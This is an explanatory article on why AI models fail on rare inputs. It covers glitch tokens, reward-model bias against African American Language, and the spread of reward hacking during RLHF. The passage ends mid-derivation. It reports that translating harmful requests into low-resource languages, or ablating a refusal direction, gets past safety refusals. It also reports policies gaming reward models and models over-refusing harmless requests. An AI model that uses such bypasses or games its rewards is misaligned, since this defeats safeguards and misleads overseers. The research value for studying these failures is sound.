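# AI Failures on Rare Inputs Within the Training Distribution

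## What does it mean for an input to be rare but still in the training distribution?

Developers train a machine-learning model on a large collection of examples, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit them. People then use the model on their own inputs, which the examples never cover evenly. A chatbot's training text, for instance, contains an enormous amount of everyday English and very little about the by-laws of any one small town, but users will ask about both. The resulting model sometimes works well on almost every kind of input but fails on one that appeared only rarely in its training data.

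These failures matter for AI safety partly because developers use some models to check others. A reward model, which scores another model's responses during training, can misjudge unusual responses or the preferences of people who rarely appear in its data. A safety classifier, which labels requests or answers as allowed or not, can miss an unusual form of harm. Assistants also refuse unusual requests they should answer, such as a toxicologist's question about lethal doses.

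### Common, rare and novel inputs

The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which different inputs appear in a model's training data. Nobody can look these probabilities up, so developers have to infer them from a sample, which is the finite collection of examples they gathered. Looking at single inputs isn't very useful, because almost any long sentence is unique. It makes more sense to group related inputs into regions, such as questions about Estonian tax law or photographs of pedestrians in snow at night. A region's coverage is the number of relevant training examples it has.

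A rare input comes from a thinly covered region of the training distribution, one whose probability is above zero but so small that the training sample contains few or no examples from it. A common input comes from a region with plenty of examples. A novel input is of a kind that has zero probability under the training distribution, so more sampling from the same source would never produce one.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) sorts material that is rare in training data by language, culture, specialist field and time. Its examples include Amharic and Sepedi, holidays little known outside their region, rare diseases, local statutes, and history that archives digitized late. The paper also counts events that happened after developers stopped collecting a model's data. By the definitions above, those events are novel rather than rare. For example,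 text written before an election cannot report the result.

A toy experiment provides a cleaner case of a novel input. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a language model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which were expected to contain no typos, then tested it on stories with typos added. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo could not also change how the text was split into tokens. Even so, the paper claims only "essentially zero exposure" to typos.

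The literature uses terms for rare and new inputs inconsistently, so readers have to check each paper's definitions. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) defines an outlier as a low-probability sample from the distribution of normal data and a novelty as a sample from a new region, but notes that some studies use such terms interchangeably. *Anomalous Example Detection in Deep Learning* (2020) uses "novelty" to mean nearly the opposite, in-distribution data that was absent from training.

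### Why a sample cannot separate rare from novel

The source of the training data can produce rare inputs but not novel ones, yet a finite training set may contain neither. If a region of inputs has probability *p*, a sample of *N* independent examples misses it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to e^(−*pN*). For a one-in-a-million region and a million examples, that is about 37%. The distinction is still useful in practice, because collecting more data from the same source will eventually yield examples from a rare region but never from a novel one.

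Statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed. A method of Alan Turing's uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to estimate the total probability of everything that has not occurred yet. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) builds on this method and uses birthdays as an example. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, while another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. Suppose a collection holds a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. The chance that the next statement concerns a person missing from the collection is then about 20%. The estimate assumes independent draws from a fixed source, an assumption that text scraped from the web fits only loosely. It also gives only a total, so it cannot distinguish missing items that were possible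 but not drawn from those that were impossible.

The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data is even less clear for the largest models. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text together, argues that it becomes ill-defined when the training data is drawn from the open world. Older benchmarks could exclude a category of object from training and treat it as new. With web-scale data, nobody can verify that a category was absent, and the categories themselves lack clear boundaries.

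Whether an input counts as rare but in the distribution also depends heavily on how coarsely one draws the regions, which is a judgement about which inputs belong together. If the source had no rhyming cake recipes in Amharic, a request for one is novel when the region is "rhyming Amharic cake recipes" and unremarkable when the region is "recipes".

Rare inputs are also not necessarily hard. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that some rare driving cases are not difficult, even when developers had no example of them. For instance, a stop sign is still easy to recognize when it stands next to a billboard that no camera has filmed before. Having few training examples of an input is a reason to suspect a weakness, but testing is still needed to confirm it.

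### A region of one in ten thousand

Developers usually summarize a model's quality by its average error, the share of inputs it gets wrong, with each kind of input counted as often as it turns up. If a region has probability *p*, the average is

average error = *p* × (error inside the region) + (1 − *p*) × (error everywhere else).

When *p* is tiny, the first term hardly matters, however badly the model does on those inputs. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016) illustrates this with face detection. Most training images are typical faces or non-faces and a few are unusual, so a detector can reach a low average error while getting most of the unusual ones wrong.

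If a region receives 1 in 10,000 inputs and a model fails on half of those, the region adds 0.0001 × 0.5, or 0.005 percentage points, to the average error. If the model errs on 2% of all other inputs, its average error is about 2.005%, and the difference would be hard to notice on a chart.

A test will probably not reveal the problem either. A test of 1,000 items drawn from the same distribution has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of containing no input from the region. If it does include one, the model still has an even chance of getting it right. A test with no failures therefore gives only a loose upper bound on the failure rate.

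Now release the model to the public. At a billion queries a day, the region receives 100,000 of them and produces about 50,000 failures. Nothing about the inputs has changed between the test and the release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make this point in general terms: evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries and deployed models process billions a day, so a test can miss failures through the difference in scale alone, even if its queries come from exactly the same distribution as the users'. (If the region also became common after release, that would be a distribution shift, and the average error would move too.)

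Both numbers are realistic. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives the traffic as of mid-2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is 1 in 10,000, or roughly 250,000 messages a day. The 50% failure rate in the example is invented. OpenAI calls its estimate initial and warns that for events this uncommon, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers a lot. For that reason, it also tests the model on deliberately difficult conversations instead of relying on ordinary traffic alone. Because those conversations are chosen to be difficult, the error rates on them are a poor guide to ordinary use.

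### Rare inputs and rare outputs

In the example so far, the input is rare. A failure can also be rare because the model seldom produces it, even when the request is common. Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get 999 refusals and then dangerous instructions. Jones and colleagues use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a single sampled response to a fixed query shows a given behaviour.

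One model might have the weak region described above, where 1 query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of one half and every other query has zero. Another might have an elicitation probability of 0.00005 on every query. Both models fail about once in 20,000 responses, and a test that takes one response per query cannot distinguish them.

Repeated sampling can tell the two models apart. If a tester collects 100 responses to each of 1,000 queries, the second model should produce about five failures. The first has a 90% chance of producing none, because the test may contain no query from its weak region. In that case, asking the same queries another million times would not help. More samples per query help a tester find rare outputs, but finding rare inputs takes more queries or better-chosen ones.

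Two of the measures that Jones and colleagues use reflect this difference. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. With the threshold at 10%, it is 1 in 10,000 for the first model and zero for the second. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one failure occurs when each of *n* queries gets one response:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ),

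where *p*ᵢ is the elicitation probability of query *i*. Over 100,000 queries it is above 99% for both models. A developer who looked only at behaviour frequency would pass the second model, and its users would still run into the failure.

### Coverage differs between stages of training

A modern chatbot is trained on several datasets, and a kind of input can be common in one and nearly absent from another. In pretraining, which comes first, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into three methods: fine-tuning on example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. In the classic form of preference training, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model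 learns to give the preferred response the higher score, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well.

Safety training is the portion of post-training examples, usually a small one, that teaches the model which requests to refuse and which to answer. Most companies don't publish the counts, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes all the data for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text. For the 32-billion-parameter "Think" version, which reasons step by step before it answers, safety datasets supply about 86,000 of the 2.25 million fine-tuning examples and about 11,900 of the 200,000 prompts for preference training. In preference training, Olmo learns directly from pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. The final reinforcement-learning stage uses roughly 100,000 prompts in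 mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category.

Those counts mix tokens with examples. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives both stages in tokens for the smaller Olmo 3 7B, with 5.93 trillion for pretraining and 45 billion for post-training, a ratio of about 130 to 1. If a region made up 1 part in 10,000 of each dataset, pretraining would include about 590 million tokens from it. The safety portion of the 32B model's fine-tuning data would include about nine examples, and the safety portion of its preference data about one.

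*Jailbroken* (2023) described how a model gains abilities in pretraining that its safety training does not cover, because the pretraining dataset is larger and more diverse. When a request relies on one of these abilities, the model can comply without its usual caution.

Safety data is mostly English, so harmful requests in other languages are a natural example of rare inputs. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested models on 200 harmful English requests and on translated variants in dozens of languages. The 32B Olmo Instruct model gave unsafe answers to none of the English originals and to 13.7% of the translated variants. It had almost certainly learned something of those languages, since it complied in them, so a lack of ability does not explain the gap. The pattern did not hold for every model. Llama 3.3 70B gave unsafe answers more often in English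 (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%), and Qwen3.5 27B stayed at or below 0.5% in both.

Neuwinger and colleagues did not measure how much text in each language the models were pretrained on, so the comparison alone cannot show that thin safety coverage is the cause. Their training experiment is better evidence. They fine-tuned the 7B Olmo model on a mix that included multilingual safety examples, and its rate of unsafe answers on the multilingual test fell from 21.5% to 4.3%, though it also refused far more harmless requests. The safety gains were nearly as large in languages that the added data did not include. Counting safety examples per language would have given zero for those languages both before and after, so their gains must have come from examples in other languages.

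## Why do models that do well on average fail where examples are few?

Part of the answer lies in what training minimizes. Training adjusts a model's parameters, its internal numbers, to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. The standard objective is the average loss over all the training examples, which splits into regions just as the average error did in the previous section:

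*L* = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*L*ₖ,

where *p*ᵣ is region *r*'s share of the training examples and *L*ᵣ is the average loss inside it. At each step the training algorithm computes the gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients:

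∇*L* = *p*₁∇*L*₁ + *p*₂∇*L*₂ + … + *p*ₖ∇*L*ₖ.

A region with 1 in 10,000 of the training examples has a weight of 1/10,000 in determining which way training moves the parameters. Badhe and colleagues add that rare facts produce sparse and erratic updates, which later updates from common data often overwrite.

### Why a rule that suits the majority can persist

A weak pull makes learning slow, but with enough training it would still correct an error that nothing else held in place. The more stubborn errors come from rules that are right almost everywhere. Suppose a medical model attributes every cough to an infection, and this is wrong only for the 1 patient in 10,000 who has a certain lung disease. Some change to the parameters would reduce the loss on those patients by *a* but make the model slightly worse on everyone else, by *b*. The average loss falls only if

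*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *b*.

With *p* = 1/10,000 and *a* = 1, the change lowers the average only if *b* is below about 0.0001. Training will keep the rule even when the exception would cost the other patients almost nothing. (Some training objectives give rare groups more weight than their share of the data.)

Badhe and colleagues describe the same effect in language models. A model may call an obscure person born in 18th-century France a peasant, because that is the most likely guess about anyone born there. They also cite a study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompts described the relevant signs.

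A model can avoid this trade-off. The pretraining loss is lower when the model gives higher probability to the word that actually comes next, so a model that can tell the rare case from the common ones does best by getting both right. A large enough network can store both the rule and the exception, in which case *b* is zero. Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that larger models lose less of their rare knowledge.

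### Feldman's long-tail argument

Image and text classifiers often fit 95–100% of their training examples, including mislabelled ones, while getting only 50–80% of test examples right. Textbooks warn against storing individual examples, because a model that memorizes noise tends to do worse on new data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a reason why memorizing can still be the best strategy available.

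Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subgroups. The class "bird" contains different species, seen from different angles and in different surroundings, and these subgroups matter even if nobody has labelled them. A single diagnosis in medical images can likewise include rarer subtypes. A few subgroups are common and a long tail are rare, so a training set of *n* examples will include many subgroups exactly once.

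Some of these single examples, or singletons, come from subgroups with a frequency of around 1/*n*. Such a subgroup will probably appear again in the next *n* inputs, so memorizing its label helps. Other singletons come from subgroups so rare that they will probably never appear again, and memorizing their labels doesn't help. Because a learner can't distinguish the two kinds from one example of each, it has to memorize both to benefit from the first.

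An example's memorization score here is the chance that the model labels it correctly when it was in the training set, minus the chance when it was not. An example that the model could have worked out from the rest of the data scores near zero.

Feldman's main theorem puts a price on failing to fit the singletons. In the simplest case it states that

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong),

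where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subgroup, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. If α is a subgroup's frequency, the chance that it appears exactly once is *n*α(1 − α)^(*n*−1). Averaging α with those chances as weights gives

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(*n*−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(*n*−1)].

Feldman calculates this for 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, with subgroup frequencies that follow Zipf's law (the *i*-th most common subgroup has frequency proportional to 1/*i*). About 17% of the examples are then singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*. With ten equally common classes, a model that guesses on the singletons gets 90% of them wrong, so its extra error is about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points.

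The lowest achievable error in this example is about 15%, and memorization can't reduce it because it comes from subgroups with no training examples. Since 17% of the training examples are singletons, Turing's estimate is that about 17% of new inputs come from those unseen subgroups, and guessing among ten classes gets 90% of them wrong.

The result depends on the shape of the tail. If every subgroup were either common or far rarer than 1/*n*, with nothing in between, nearly all singletons would be useless and ignoring them would cost almost nothing. It also rests on several assumptions:

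- The examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the learner does not know in advance which subgroups are common.
- All members of a subgroup share one label, and the labels of other subgroups are little help in predicting it.
- Learning the label of one member tends to make the model right about the other members.
- A singleton's recorded label is more likely to be right than any alternative.

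The second assumption needs the most scrutiny, because a model that can infer a rare subgroup's label from other data can fit the example without memorizing anything.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang looked for the predicted effect in real image classifiers and found many memorized training examples whose removal significantly lowered accuracy on particular test images that looked similar. This is good evidence that the effect exists in image classification, but the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear whether the theoretical settings generalize to more typical datasets.

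Limiting memorization therefore hurts rare groups most. Compressing a model limits memorization, as does training it with differential privacy, which caps the influence of any single example. In one comparison that Feldman cites, private training cut accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. Another study found that the additional errors made by privately trained models are mostly on atypical examples or outliers.

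None of this guarantees that a model will learn any particular rare subgroup. Getting one singleton wrong adds less than 1/*n* to average error, and singletons matter in the theorem because there are thousands of them.

### Glitch tokens

An extreme case of thin coverage comes from how language models take in text. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs that are common in a sample of text. The model learns an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the network.

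Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, usually on a smaller dataset, and they often reuse an old one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* models, for instance, extend the tokenizer behind GPT-4o and o4-mini. As a result, a string can be common in the tokenizer's data but nearly absent from the model's. The string then gets its own token, called a glitch token, but training hardly ever updates that token's embedding, so the embedding carries almost no information.

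A well-known example from 2023 is the token " davidjl", with a leading space. Willison reported in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 could not repeat it and produced "jndl" or "JDL" instead. The token may come from the username of someone who had posted more than 163,000 times in a Reddit forum devoted to counting.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find such tokens automatically, in three steps:

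1. They check the tokenizer itself and set aside tokens that ordinary text can never produce, along with fragments of characters.
2. They rank the remaining tokens by how untrained their embeddings look. In many models, training shrinks the embeddings of unused tokens towards zero, so a very small embedding is a warning sign. In models that share one set of embeddings between input and output, they measure how close each token is to tokens known to be unused.
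3. They take the most suspicious 2% and prompt the model to repeat each one. A token counts as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of even 1%.

"Fishing for Magikarp" reports confirmed under-trained tokens in every model tested, typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. These are tokens that a model saw rarely or never in training. The most informative comparisons are between models that share a tokenizer but not training data. The GPT-NeoX tokenizer and the GPT-NeoX 20B model were trained on the same dataset, and only 10 of 993 suspicious tokens failed. OLMo v1.7 used that tokenizer with different training data, and 178 of 993 failed. The models differ in other ways too, but for OLMo the researchers could also count how often each token appeared in training, and the counts correlated strongly with the warning signs used to flag suspicious tokens.

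A token can exist because of a single document. Land and Bartolo traced several long under-trained tokens in the coding model StarCoder2 to one file in the open data used to build it. The file repeated a string of mock Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be.

Besides mismatched data, the choice of vocabulary entries can also leave tokens under-trained. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers with vocabularies of similar size, built from the same text and identical for the first 90% of their entries. One filled the remaining 10% with more word fragments and the other with multi-word phrases. The tokenizer with multi-word phrases produced far fewer under-trained tokens.

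Newer models still have glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole vocabulary of ten models, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and GLM-4.7. Each model had to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters, and a token counted as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. In each model, 12–20% of tokens were glitches. On repetition alone, the figure was about 7% for Qwen3.8-27B and 8% for the larger Gemma 4 model. These rates don't show that the problem has grown since 2024, because one wrong answer was enough to count a token as a glitch, a much looser criterion than Land and Bartolo's.

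Tang and colleagues also list Claude Opus 5 among the affected models, but the post they cite, Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), instead describes strange replies to an unfinished prompt made of ordinary words.

A model can have the knowledge needed to answer a question but fail because a glitch token doesn't connect to it. "Fortawesome" is the name of an icon library and, in one tokenizer, a single glitch token. When asked about it, the model described a game about building forts. When the name was written with a space in the middle, it split into ordinary tokens, and the model described the icon library correctly. Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with a sequence of shorter, well-trained tokens that spell the same string, without changing the model. This fixed 85% of the failures on average. The choice of sequence mattered, since splitting each token into the two parts it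 was merged from fixed only about 40%.

### Harmful requests in low-resource languages

Models fail in a subtler way in languages with little text on the web. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Ten languages had more than 1% each, seven had 0.1–1%, and six (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) had less than 0.1%. Each model received 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests per language, and another language model judged whether it had refused.

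The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the low-resource group. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource group. The gap varied a lot by model. Gemma's refusals of harmful requests fell from 94.5% to 70.3%, and Qwen's from 85.6% to 28.8%. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of the harmful requests and 5.4% of the harmless ones.

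Either of two explanations could account for these refusal rates. The models may not distinguish harmful from harmless requests in these languages, or they may distinguish them internally but still not refuse the harmful ones. To test which is true, Aziz and colleagues recorded the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests in the high-resource languages. They subtracted the average activity for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, which gave a direction in the space of internal activity. A request's harmfulness score is how far its activity lies along that direction.

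Removing this direction from the models' activity cut the refusal rate for harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. The direction also still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in the low-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one.

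But harmful requests scored lower overall in the low-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse. Artificially adding more of the direction restored many of the refusals. This is the "action failure" in the title, where the information about harm is present but too weak to trigger a refusal. It is also a fair example of a majority rule that persists, since a cut-off that suits English and languages close to it is too high for Khmer.

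The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. In the text, Aziz and colleagues conclude more cautiously that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. They also built a small classifier on the internal activity, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, and used it to decide when to add the direction. Refusals of harmful requests in the low-resource languages rose to 67.2%, though the models also refused 12.7% of harmless requests. In Gemma, nearly all the remaining misses were requests that the classifier had labelled harmless. In Qwen, about two-thirds were requests that it had labelled correctly, but adding the direction still didn't produce a refusal.

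Pretraining may have covered these languages well enough for the concept of harm to carry over to them, while safety training, mostly in English, linked that concept to refusal less firmly in these languages than in English. This would fit the training experiment by Neuwinger and colleagues, in which safety examples in some languages improved behaviour in others. It is still an inference, because Aziz and colleagues did not vary the training data, and Common Crawl shares are only a rough guide to what any model was trained on. All three models are also small by current standards.

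### When related examples fill the gap

Language models often cope well with rare inputs. Most long sentences are new to them, so they would be nearly useless if rarity alone caused failure. *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation* (White and Arase, 2026) tested this with pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Irene hired that man" and "Irene hired those man". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The researchers then swapped in other words of varying rarity, producing sentences like "Irene revitalized that procurator".

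For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 79.7% on the original sentences, 72.5% with common replacement words, 71.7% with rare ones and 70.8% with very rare ones. Most of the drop came from the swap itself, which tends to make sentences less plausible whatever words are used. Across the four models tested, accuracy was 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points lower with very rare words than with common ones. The test covers only English, and its word frequencies come from general collections of text that may not match the models' training data. Still, the very rare words appear less than once in ten million words of ordinary text, and the models favored correct grammar almost as often with them as with common words.

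The gradient helps to explain why grammar survives and other things don't. A small training step of size η changes the loss in a rare region by approximately

−η × (∇*L* · ∇*L*_rare),

where the dot stands for the product that is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they conflict. Common examples supply nearly all of ∇*L*. If they pull the parameters in the direction the rare region needs, its loss falls along with theirs, however few examples it has of its own. Every sentence with "that man" or "those books" teaches agreement, and the lesson applies to "procurator" as well.

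For an arbitrary fact, the product is close to zero. Knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help predict a stranger's, which is the case Feldman's second assumption describes. Glitch tokens are similar, because text that doesn't contain a token provides no useful training signal for its input embedding. In the cough example, the product is negative, because more data about ordinary patients strengthens the rule that fails the rare ones.

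Models may do better when a rare input combines familiar things. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine memorized rare pieces in ways it never saw in training. A model that has learned an unusual bird and an unusual camera angle separately might recognize the bird from that angle.

It is hard to predict how much related examples will help, even in a single task. Aziz and colleagues adjusted their classifier with examples from one low-resource language and tested it on the others, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed harm and false alarms. With Gemma's internal activity as input, the classifier scored 0.912 on the language it had examples from and 0.908 on the others. With Llama's, the score fell from 0.804 to 0.628.

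## How do a reward model's errors on rare cases spread through training?

How far a model can generalize from related examples matters a great deal for reward models, because nobody can collect human judgments on every kind of response to every kind of prompt. The standard way to learn from people's choices between pairs of responses, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

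P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))),

where *r* is the reward model's score. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The finished model will then score anything, including kinds of response that nobody compared and responses to people whose preferences nobody asked about.

### Who and what is missing from preference data

Developers often know little about the people who label their data, and those people may not resemble the users. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied speakers of African American Language, a group that the data underrepresents. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada.

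Researchers tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, a public test in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better response higher. After the researchers removed programming questions, 1,843 items remained, nearly all in what their paper calls White Mainstream English. They used rule-based software to translate the prompts and both responses into African American Language. Ten rules change the grammar ("What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?"), and ten more change spellings to reflect pronunciation.

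All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated items, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In the mainstream English version of the PIN example, one reward model scored a refusal above a response that supplied the PIN. After translation, it scored the response that supplied the PIN higher.

Some of the drop may come from the translation rather than the dialect. In an evaluation by the developers of the pronunciation rules, speakers rated the output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. Mire and colleagues also reused the labels from the original items instead of asking speakers of African American Language which translated responses they preferred.

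The results on text written by people were mixed. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 pairs of texts taken from social media posts and transcribed speech, each pair with one version in mainstream English and one in African American Language. Six reward models gave significantly higher scores to the mainstream versions, nine gave significantly higher scores to the African American Language versions, and two showed no significant difference. The texts were not answers to prompts, so they are a poor match for what reward models normally score.

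In a third test, every reward model scored responses in mainstream English higher, even when the prompt was in African American Language. It is less clear that this is a mistake, because Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than one that used standard English. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of a fault, though it is modest.

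Mire and colleagues used an automatic dialect classifier and found that African American Language is underrepresented in the datasets used to train these reward models. They call this a plausible, partial explanation for the gap, but they did not test whether training a reward model on more African American Language would close it.

Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, proposes a mechanism for reward models' errors on rare cases. Earlier research found units in language models that respond mainly to rare words. Liu suggests that reward models similarly develop separate circuits (groups of units that work together on a task) for rare preferences. Because those circuits would receive little training signal, their scores would be overconfident and inconsistent. The paper gives an upper bound on the error on rare cases, with one term that grows with the number of specialized circuits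 and shrinks as rare training examples accumulate.

Liu also describes how to test the idea by comparing each unit's activity on common and rare preferences, then altering the suspected units to see whether the scores change. Liu did not run this test or any other experiment, and the position paper states its bound without deriving it. The hypothesis fits the argument that rare regions have little influence on the gradient, but there is no direct evidence yet that reward models contain such circuits.

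### How optimization makes a rare error common

If people only used a reward model to grade existing responses, an error on 1 response in 1,000 would affect 1 grade in 1,000. But developers use its scores to train another model, called the policy, and training changes which responses are common. The usual objective is to maximize

average score − β × KL divergence.

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. To compute it, take the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one, and average over the responses the policy gives. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. Developers include the penalty because they expect the reward model to be less reliable on responses unlike those it learned from.

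The policy that does best on this objective has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β).

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the starting model's responses has a flaw, and the reward model mistakenly scores those responses 0.5 points higher than the rest. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies their odds by e^5, or about 148, so they make up 13% of the new policy's responses. If the reward model adds a full point instead, the factor is about 22,000 and the flawed responses make up 96%. Either error would barely show up in a test of the reward model on the starting model's responses.

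Actual training approaches this outcome in many small steps. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe each step with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Let ω be a response's probability after the step divided by its probability before. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, such as opening with "Okay", the change in its share of responses is the covariance between ω and having the trait. Since ω averages 1 over all responses, this amounts to

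new share = old share × average ω among responses with the trait.

A rare trait therefore spreads slowly in absolute terms at first, then faster as it becomes more common. If each training step raises the odds of a trait by 10%, a trait found in 1 in 10,000 responses will appear in about 1 in 100 after 48 steps and in half of them after 97. Selection cannot introduce a trait that the model has no chance of producing, but language models give almost every possible response some small probability.

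A trait can spread without causing high scores if it tends to occur in responses that get them. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each prompt included a hint from another person. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The reward was accurate, so fixing errors in the reward model would not have prevented this.

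In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) observed errors spreading in a much larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They trained it for 200 steps to write a counselor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences. The share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. In a separate run on short stories, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt asked for.

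The reward model's scores rose throughout both runs, but quality on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell. On a test of simulated counseling conversations, which an AI judge rates from 1 to 6, the policy's score dropped from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 at the end. On a creative-writing test scored out of 100, it dropped from 58.9 to 54.8. This is reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward through features that do not improve its responses.

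Baldo and colleagues point out that "Okay" is a harmless way to start one reply but becomes a problem when most replies start that way. A reward model that scores one reply at a time has no information about the others. A small preference for "Okay" could therefore accurately reflect the psychologists' choices and still lead to a bad policy. Letting the model see its own earlier replies did not solve the problem. When the researchers repeated the experiment with conversations of up to four replies, the benchmark score again rose and then fell.

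The patterns also spread to the reasoning that the story-writing policy produced before it wrote, which the reward model never scored. The share of this reasoning that named the Reddit forum where the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward was meant to encourage a playful style, but in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it also tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in ChatGPT's other responses.

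During training, mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it, although the reward applied only to samples with the prompt. OpenAI also found many examples containing the creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, a later model, and describes a loop in which developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product, Codex, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

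The references to goblins were mostly funny, but a more harmful habit could spread the same way from a narrow setting into general use, and it might be harder to spot than an unusual word.

### Errors among the highest-scoring responses matter most

Since optimization moves the policy towards high scores, an error there should do more damage than an equally large error among low scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, prove a version of this. Their Theorem 1 depends on four assumptions:

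- Training finds the best possible policy for the objective above.
- For each prompt, the true rewards of the starting model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A response's true reward is then its percentile, so 0.9 means better than 90% of what the starting model would write.
- The reward model's score depends only on the true reward, through a function *f* that is the same for every prompt.
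- The scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model may put responses in the wrong order, but it cannot bunch its scores together or stretch them out.

Under these assumptions the KL divergence depends only on β. No rearrangement of the ranking changes it. The policy's expected true reward is

∫₀¹ *f*⁻¹(*u*) e^(*u*/β) d*u* / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)],

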